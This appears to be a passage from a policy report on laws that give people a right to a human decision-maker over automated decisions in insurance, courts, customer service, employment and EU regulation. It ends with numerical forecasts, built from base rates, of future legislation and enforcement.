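American states have gone further in health insurance than in any other private sector. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on group data. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska have passed laws with similar aims,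 and Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly".

Patients can benefit from these laws without knowing about the software. State insurance regulators can inspect an insurer's procedures, and a patient in California can ask for an independent medical review, in which outside doctors can overturn the denial. The review is a stronger remedy than an employee gets under SB 947.

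Federal law is the main obstacle for these state laws. It bars states from regulating how private Medicare plans decide claims, so the laws would not have helped Gene Lokken, whose estate is suing UnitedHealth. It also bars them from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than half of Americans with insurance through work. Federal rules require a health professional to review medical denials in private Medicare plans, but patients mostly have to enforce this requirement through Medicare's appeals process.

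The other weakness is rubber-stamping, which Cigna's customers accuse its doctors of. A law that requires a doctor to make the decision does little if the doctor never opens the file. Arizona has tried to prevent this by requiring the medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

Well-organised groups have supported these laws. The California Medical Association sponsored the state's law on insurers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists three more Californian laws from 2026 that unions sponsored. One keeps licensed professionals as the decision-makers in clinical practice, one requires public school employees to be people, and one stops the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI. This route fits Charles Epp's argument that rights need organisations behind them. But doctors and teachers are also protecting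 their own work, and their interests can differ from those of the people they serve, since a pupil with a human teacher may still have her school place decided by software.

### Judgments reserved to judges

Under Italy's AI law, in force since 10 October 2025, only judges may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what rulings to adopt. Courts may use AI to organise their work. The rule for public administration is weaker, allowing AI to support a decision as long as an official remains responsible for it.

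This is full exclusion, because the parties cannot agree to let a machine decide. It covers more cases than the French rule of 1978, which only stopped courts from relying on automated personality profiles. Full exclusion also avoids most of the dispute about accuracy, because nobody needs to show that an AI judge would make more mistakes than a human.

The article does not specify a penalty or a remedy. A litigant who suspects that a judge signed a chatbot's draft would have to appeal, and would need evidence such as invented precedents in the judgment. A competent draft might go unnoticed. Like the judge in *Loomis*, an Italian judge could truthfully say that the software was only one influence among several. The rule is therefore likely to stop a ministry from installing an automated court, but unlikely to stop a busy judge from relying too heavily on AI.

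### Reaching a person in customer service

California's AB 1609, which Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, addresses customer service, where more people encounter software than in court. It requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and to offer access to a person. The law applies from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609*.

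As introduced, AB 1609 gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a live representative, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). Business groups objected to the cost in CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). The signed version requires only a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

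The EU has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, covers traders that use online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. A consumer can ask to deal with a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The trader has to provide someone who speaks the language of the pre-contract information. National consumer authorities enforce the rule.

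Spain's customer service law of December 2025 covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Customers can ask to speak to a person and should normally reach one within three minutes. Companies may not make an automated system the only way to get help. They have until late December 2026 to adapt.

The US has no general federal law of this kind, though *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) argues that it needs one. These laws are popular, and compliance is fairly easy to check, since an official can call a company and time the wait. But they are the least like a right to a human decision, because the person who answers may only be able to read out the software's refusal. AB 1609 could still help a refused customer find out what happened, and a company that has to pay for a call might give its staff some power to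 settle complaints. Customers could rely on staff having that power only if a law required it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest law on AI itself. It classifies many systems that affect people's lives as high-risk, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, ignore or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a suspect's face, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

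These oversight duties give individuals no matching right. An applicant rejected by a bank's software cannot demand that the bank's overseer review her case. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products are safe and lawful, but it does not have to settle her dispute. The overseer might monitor thousands of decisions for signs that the system is failing without reading any individual file. That could prevent more mistakes than individual reviews, but it would give the applicant nothing she could enforce.

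Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can require the organisation that made it to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the final decision, so she doesn't have to show that the decision was "solely" automated. But the right is only to an explanation, and the act's main list of fines does not mention Article 86.

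Both provisions will take longer to matter than lawmakers planned. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delay also covers the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so it will probably be of little use until those rules apply.

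### California's opt-out

In 2023 California's legislature passed a resolution adopting the principles of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, including the one on opting out of automated systems in favour of a person. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has since written binding rules that partly implement that principle. Businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027.

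The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the European test for meaningful human involvement, but it does not mention time.

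A business that uses software to make decisions about people must tell them beforehand and let them opt out, or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Most businesses will probably choose the appeal, because it lets them automate every decision and pay a reviewer only for the disputed ones. The opt-out right will then work mainly as a right to contest decisions.

The rules may help the Los Angeles driver whom SB 947 leaves out, because they cover independent contractors. If software alone closed her account, the company would have had to let her opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterward. A job applicant has less protection, since an employer can refuse the opt-out for hiring tools that it uses only to assess applicants' abilities, provided the tools work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. A borrower who is refused a loan may have no protection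 under the rules, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks collect under federal financial law.

CalPrivacy originally proposed wider rules that would also have covered some software that only assisted a human decision-maker. It narrowed them in 2025 after businesses complained about the cost and Newsom urged caution in April. That October, Newsom cited the rules as a reason to veto SB 7. Only CalPrivacy and the state's attorney general can enforce them. Congress could also pass a law overriding them, along with other state laws on AI.

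### Constitutions

A constitutional right is harder to cut back than a statute, and judges can use it to strike statutes down. The US guarantee of due process has already helped welfare claimants and teachers challenge the state, but a well-tested machine might satisfy it without a human decision-maker.

Constitutions give stronger support to a human judge. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and its drafters in 1949 can only have meant people. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a case in which a judge had consulted ChatGPT before ordering an insurer to support an autistic child's treatment. The court let the ruling stand because the judge had not handed the decision to ChatGPT, but it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. Litigants in Colombia can now invoke that principle without waiting for a law like Italy's.

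Extending a constitutional right to a human decision-maker to cover banks and employers would be difficult. Most constitutions say little about private companies, so campaigners would have to persuade a court to read a new duty into the existing text or win a majority for an amendment. The German judges who created a right to informational self-determination in 1983 showed that courts can read new protections into a constitution, but they were ruling on a census ordered by the state.

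### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

The convention requires states to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. If a system significantly affects someone's human rights, the state must also ensure "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights". The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard.

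The treaty does not itself give anyone a right to a human decision. Each state can choose its own safeguards, and it can either apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. It can also exempt activities that protect national security. A refused applicant cannot take a breach of the treaty to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a different treaty. States report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss a state's failure to comply but cannot order a remedy.

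The treaty may matter more as a reason to legislate. A ministry that has to implement it will probably copy an existing article, and if it copies Article 22 or Brazil's version, it will copy the weaknesses too.

### Why Britain's call for human control is not an individual right

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published his statement as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham was worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses.

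The compact would be an agreement between governments about AI systems as a whole. Individuals would have no claim under it, because it would not specify who holds a right, which decisions they can challenge or which court can give them a remedy. Human control here means that people can supervise a powerful system and stop it. A government could fully honour that promise while software alone refused loan applications, as long as someone could switch the software off.

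The compact could still lead to individual rights if governments wrote its principle of oversight into national law. Britain does not seem close to doing so. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). In February Britain had made it easier for companies to let software make decisions alone, and a refused applicant there has to rely on Articles 22A to 22D to have a person look at her case.

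## Forecasts for the right to a human decision-maker

The older rights give a rough idea of how long each step towards a stronger right to a human decision-maker might take. The table counts years from an influential early proposal, rounded to the nearest year. A large penalty means one of more than €5 million.

| Right | Proposal | First effective law | First leading judgment for a claimant | First large penalty |
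|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Warren and Brandeis, 1890 | New York, 1903: 12 years | *Pavesich*, 1905: 14 years | ChoicePoint, 2006: 115 years |
| Erasure | Mayer-Schönberger, 2007 | GDPR, 2016: 9 years | *Google Spain*, 2014: 7 years | Google in Sweden, 2020: 13 years |
| Rule on automated decisions | French commission, 1975 | France, 1978: 2 years | *SCHUFA*, 2023: 48 years | Uber, 2026: 51 years |

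ChoicePoint, an American data broker, paid a $10 million penalty after selling people's records to criminals posing as businesses. Sweden's data protection authority fined Google about €7 million for mishandling delisting requests.

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. French lawyers were discussing a right to be forgotten in the 1960s, and counting from then would add about 40 years to each figure for erasure. The last row is the most useful for forecasting a right to a human decision. France legislated quickly, but claimants waited almost half a century for a leading judgment, so a forecast that a law will pass is weak evidence about whether anyone will enforce it.

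### Proposals that failed

The table is also misleading because it includes only rights that exist. Anyone who estimated a new right's chances from these three would conclude that every proposal eventually succeeds.

The best-known failed American bill on automated systems is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large companies assess how their systems affect people and report to the Federal Trade Commission. Its sponsors have introduced it in four successive Congresses since 2019, but no version has reached a floor vote. Representative Zoe Lofgren's privacy bill is more relevant here because its 2019 version included a right to human review of important automated decisions. She introduced the bill for the fourth time in March 2026, according to Free State Foundation's *Later Rather Than Sooner* (2026).

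Two broader privacy bills got further. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's law. The first draft of the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have let people opt out of algorithms in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Its sponsors dropped that provision in June, and the committee then cancelled its vote on the bill.

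The current proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would let people opt out of profiling that drives decisions on health care, housing or employment, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September in *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). Congress had passed no general privacy law by early December.

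Many state bills have died too. California's governor vetoed SB 7 in 2025, and Virginia's vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's AI Act the same year. PYMNTS reported that bills in Massachusetts and other states would have guaranteed human review of employment decisions, and that none had become law. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a New York proposal for a right to opt out of an automated system and work with a person instead. The two AI bills that New York's legislature passed in 2026 required only notices and annual reports, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026).

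A failed bill can later become law. Vermont enacted a privacy law in June 2026 after a 2024 attempt failed (Folks, 2026). SB 7 returned in 2026 as SB 947, which the governor signed.

### Base rates

A forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes give a first estimate. Suppose *k* of *n* states adopt a law within *t* years. If every state without the law is equally likely to adopt it at any time, the yearly rate is

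*r* = −ln(1 − *k*/*n*) / *t*

and the chance that a particular state without the law adopts it within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*rT*).

The formula uses a logarithm because each adoption leaves fewer states that could still adopt the law. Simply dividing *k*/*n* by *t* would therefore make the rate too low.

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in June 2018. Seven years later, 19 of the other 49 states had one, an adoption rate of −ln(30/49)/7, or 7.0% a year. Four more states followed in 2026. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counts 23 states in total, while Privacy World's *Oklahoma Act Relating to Data Privacy* (2026) counts 24. CodaMail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that some lists leave out Florida, whose law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Counting Florida makes little difference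 to the rate over the 8.4 years to December 2026, which is 7.1% without it and 7.5% with it. At 7% a year, a state without a law has a 13% chance of passing one within two years, so about three or four of the remaining states should do so.

Laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches spread much faster. California passed the first in September 2002, and by April 2017, 47 of the other 49 states had followed. That gives −ln(2/49)/14.5, or 22% a year, and a two-year chance of 36%. Alabama and South Dakota completed the set in 2018. (The formula fails once every state has adopted the law, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the calculation has to stop just before then.)

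Breach notification laws had two advantages over general privacy laws. They imposed a simple duty that arose only after a breach, and in 2005 California's law forced ChoicePoint to disclose one, which showed other states what protection their residents lacked. A right to a human reviewer is harder to define and costs companies money even when nothing has gone wrong. General privacy laws are therefore the better reference class for this right.

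The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Recent Lull in State Privacy Laws, Explained* (2026) reports that no state passed a privacy law for nearly two years before Oklahoma did in March 2026. At 7% a year, the 30 states then without one would have been expected to pass three or four laws in that time, and the chance of none was about 1 in 40. Three more states followed Oklahoma within three months. States watch each other and Congress, so their laws come in clusters, and a forecast for any short period should have a wide margin of error.

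The number of laws does not show how strong they are. EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) reports that EPIC and a consumer group earlier graded 19 state laws, failing eight and giving none an A. EPIC campaigns for stricter laws, but its view that Oklahoma's law is weak fits the pattern described in ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026), in which Republican states add exemptions while Democratic states add duties.

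For something that has never happened, the first formula gives zero, which is too confident. A common alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. The Algorithmic Accountability Act has not passed in four Congresses, so the rule gives it a chance of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1 in 6, in the next one. Lofgren's bill gets the same figure. For each bill, the rule gives a chance of 1 − (5/6 × 6/7), or 29%, of passing in at least one of the next two Congresses.

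These figures are too high because the rule assumes a one-half chance of success before the first attempt, and no new bill in Congress starts with odds that good. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each of the 49 privacy bills of 2026 counts as one, the rule gives the next bill 1 chance in 51, or 2%. The right figure for the next Congress lies between 2% and the higher figures, and estimating it requires evidence about politics.

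### Opinion, lobbying and the price of a decision

In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% were in favour. But people rarely vote on the issue, and many do not know their existing rights. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, PPC Land reports. Public support for human decisions probably helps a bill more once it has reached a governor's desk than before.

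Companies have more reason to follow each bill closely. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua reported, and the California Farm Bureau objected in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill targeted low-risk uses of software. SB 947 still passed, after its supporters removed its coverage of contractors and its provision for private lawsuits. Industry opposition seems to weaken a law more than it lowers the chance of passing one.

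The trade association CCIA, whose report Jones summarises, argues that differing state laws raise costs and asks for one national framework. Its members might accept some individual rights in exchange for a law that overrides state laws. Federal bills in 2022 and 2024 offered roughly that bargain, and both failed.

AI decisions are getting cheaper, which makes human ones relatively more expensive. Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour and spends 12 minutes on a file, so each review costs $10. That is ten times the price of a software decision at $1, and a thousand times if that price falls to one cent. Companies will fight a right to be excluded from automated decisions harder than a right to contest them, because exclusion costs $10 every time. If 2% of people ask for a review, contesting adds an average of only 20 cents per decision.

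European regulators already think AI is contributing to a surge in complaints, and software that can draft an appeal in seconds might raise the share of people who contest a refusal from 2% to 20%. Review would then cost an average of $2 per decision, and companies would have a new reason to lobby to be allowed to use software for the reviews, as they already are in Brazil.

### Five forecasts about new law

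Each forecast runs to 31 December of the year named.

| Forecast | Probability | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second US state bars employers from dismissing or disciplining workers solely on software's recommendation, by 2028 | 55% | One chamber of a large state's legislature passes such a bill in 2027 | Congress overrides state laws on AI at work |
| The EU adopts text allowing an automated decision under the contract exception even where a person could decide, by 2028 | 40% | Parliament's position accepts the member states' recital | Parliament rejects the change, or votes to split the GDPR from the package |
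| The first court to rule on Uber's €825 million fine leaves at least part of it standing | 70% | The authority publishes a large count of suspended drivers | Uber proves that people decided the permanent removals |
| Congress gives people a right to human review of private companies' automated decisions, by 2030 | 10% | A bill with such a right passes a committee with votes from both parties | Congress passes a national AI law without one |
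| A general treaty in force gives individuals a right to have a person decide or review, by 2035 | 7% | Governments open negotiations on such a treaty by 2028 | The Council of Europe settles for guidance under its AI convention |

For a second state to pass a law like SB 947 by the end of 2028, it would have to follow California within two and a quarter years. In the two earlier cases, the second state took two and a half years for breach notification and two years and eight months for privacy, when Virginia acted in March 2021. Since neither would have met the deadline, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance. Applying the 7% yearly rate to all 49 other states gives more than 99%, which is implausibly high because that average includes the years when states were copying a model that others had tested.

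A better estimate counts only the states where such a bill has a real chance. If there are eight, and each has a 5% chance of passing one in each of its 2027 and 2028 sessions, the chance that at least one state does so is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Unions and legislators already have bills to reintroduce. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* describes several that are broader than California's and cover contractors as well as employees. A weaker bill like California's should be easier to pass.

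However, the states that acted in 2026 chose milder laws. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) describes the Colorado and Connecticut laws as focused on disclosure. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell workers and applicants about software that is a "substantial factor" in decisions, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* (2026). A disclosure law of this kind would not count toward this forecast.

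Federal preemption is a smaller threat to this forecast than to most others. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the most comprehensive federal AI bill, still a discussion draft, would not preempt state laws on AI in employment. The firm predicts that those laws are "highly likely to remain intact" even if Congress enacts the draft as written.

**Article 22.** The EU can change its laws quickly. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act alongside the GDPR amendments in November 2025, and the member states gave the AI Act changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Changing the GDPR is harder, and the original regulation took more than four years. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the member states' October position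 to cause arguments because it mostly makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

GDPR-Omnibus' *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments proposed in the European Parliament by their effect on privacy, gives positive totals to the Greens, the Socialists and the Left. Those three groups do not have a majority, so the outcome depends largely on the centre-right, which is divided. The next European elections are in 2029, which gives all sides a reason to finish by the end of 2028. Assuming a 75% chance that some amendment of the GDPR passes by then, and an even chance that it includes the looser contract test, the chance that the looser test passes by then is about 38%, or roughly 40%.

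A change to a recital would be enough to satisfy the forecast. The chance that the looser test ends up in Article 22 itself is much lower, perhaps 10%, because the member states have already moved it out of the article and Parliament's draft largely keeps the existing safeguards.

**The Uber fine.** Dutch courts have annulled or reduced several of the Dutch data protection authority's fines. In 2020 a court annulled its €575,000 fine against VoetbalTV, a streaming service for amateur football (van Mil, 2021, *Dutch Court annuls GDPR fine imposed on streaming platform VoetbalTV*). The Amsterdam court later overturned a €525,000 fine against the publisher DPG Media, according to Brinkhof, the law firm that won the case. Another court reduced a bankruptcy trustee's fine to €58,125 because it found the trustee's conduct less serious than the regulator had claimed (Taylor Wessing, 2025, *Hefty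 fine for Dutch bankruptcy trustee for breaching privacy rules*).

Results elsewhere are mixed. PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026) records that French courts upheld Criteo's €40 million fine and cut Amazon France Logistique's from €32 million to €15 million, and that a Rome court annulled OpenAI's. In Luxembourg, a court upheld Amazon's €746 million fine in 2025, but an appeal overturned it a year later. Of these seven fines, the first ruling upheld two in full and four at least in part. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 33% chance that the next fine is upheld in full at its first ruling and a 56% chance that it is upheld at least in part.

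Both figures are probably a little low as estimates of the chance that the infringement finding against Uber survives, since reversals make news more often than confirmations. The two most prominent annulments also rested on grounds that do not obviously apply to Uber. In the Amazon case, the Luxembourg regulator had never assessed whether the company was negligent. The Dutch authority decided Uber's case five months after the ruling that annulled that decision, so it had time to avoid the same mistake. In the OpenAI case, the Italian regulator had lost its jurisdiction to Ireland, whereas Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

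The amount of the fine is more vulnerable. The authority based the maximum on turnover from after the conduct ended, Dutch courts reduce fines when proceedings take too long, and Uber argues that few drivers lost their accounts. There is about a 25% chance that the first ruling upholds the full €824,990,000.

**A federal right.** Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That makes hearings and committee votes on automated decisions more likely, but until January 2029 a bill will need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. His administration has spent two years trying to remove state rules on automated decisions. A bill has a better chance in the 121st Congress, which begins in 2029 with a new president.

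Congress has a 30% chance of passing a general privacy or AI law by the end of 2030, and such a law would have a 30% chance of including human review, so the chance of both is 9%. The second estimate is low because the sponsors of the 2024 bill dropped its opt-out before the committee voted. For the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which contains no right to a human reviewer, a 4% chance of passing in the next Congress seems more realistic than 1 in 6.

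Most published forecasts on these questions use words rather than numerical probabilities. In September, Quinlan (2026) reported experts' forecast in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, and so far they have been right. British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" for a chance of 10% to 20%, but other readers might take it to mean 2%, so nobody can tell how well calibrated the experts were. Their forecast also covered only the last months of one Congress.

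Three treaties since 2014 could have given individuals a right to a human reviewer: the African Union's Malabo Convention, Convention 108+ and the Council of Europe's AI convention. None did so expressly, although the AI convention's explanatory report recommends human review as an example. Based on those three treaties, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of expressly including the right. Governments would also have to draft another general treaty and bring it into force, and the Malabo Convention took nine years from adoption to taking effect. If the chance that they do both by 2035 is 35%, the chance of an express treaty right by then is 7%.

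Convention 108+ has a much better chance of taking effect by 2035, about 80%, but it only requires somebody to consider the person's views. A treaty limited to one sector could also come sooner, such as the one on platform work that the International Labour Organization has been negotiating, but it would not count as a general treaty.

### Forecasts about enforcement

SB 947 applies from July 2027, and there is about a 40% chance that a Californian official will have publicly fined or sued an employer under it by the end of 2028. New York City received two complaints in roughly two years under its hiring law. But dismissed employees in California will at least get a notice saying that software was involved, which New York's rejected applicants often did not. The estimate would rise to perhaps 60% if there were a budget for extra investigators, and it should fall to 20% if the Labor Commissioner's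 office received only a handful of complaints in the first year.

American officials can collect large sums when they work together. In October 2026, General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by a group of state attorneys general over its sharing of drivers' data, a little more than two years after Texas first acted against the company. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy*, argues that privacy statutes strengthened the states' older consumer protection claims. That case involved the data of a great many drivers, but under SB 947, with its basic penalty of $500 per violation, officials would have to prove 2,000 unlawful dismissals to obtain $1 million in basic penalties.

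If a second state copies California's law, there is about a 30% chance that its officials will have used it against an employer by the end of 2030. Multiplied by the 55% chance that a second state passes such a law, that gives about a 17% chance of a second law that has been enforced. A private right of action would raise the chance of enforcement more than anything else, perhaps to 70% in any state that included one. Legislators could plausibly include one. AB 1883, a workplace surveillance bill that Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, let employees sue in the version the California Senate passed, according to the California Farm Bureau.

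In Europe, authorities have imposed one fine above €100 million under Article 22 in the eight and a half years since the GDPR began to apply. That rate of about 12% a year implies a 21% chance of another by the end of 2028. A more cautious estimate is 15%, because the Uber case took more than six years from complaint to fine, so a fine by then would almost certainly have to come from an investigation that is already well advanced. A leak or announcement of a draft decision against another large platform would raise this estimate.

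Smaller fines are more likely. There is about a 50% chance that a European authority will have fined an employer for unlawfully letting software reject applicants by the end of 2029, two years after the coordinated action on recruitment. The chance rises to about 65% if most authorities open formal investigations in 2027, and drops to 30% if they only send out questionnaires.

Uber's drivers may have to wait past all of these dates. In August 2026, the company was still contesting its December 2023 fine, 32 months after the authority imposed it. In October, the EDPB recorded no final judicial decision on the new €825 million fine. The chance that any court will have ruled on the new fine by the end of 2028 is about 40%.
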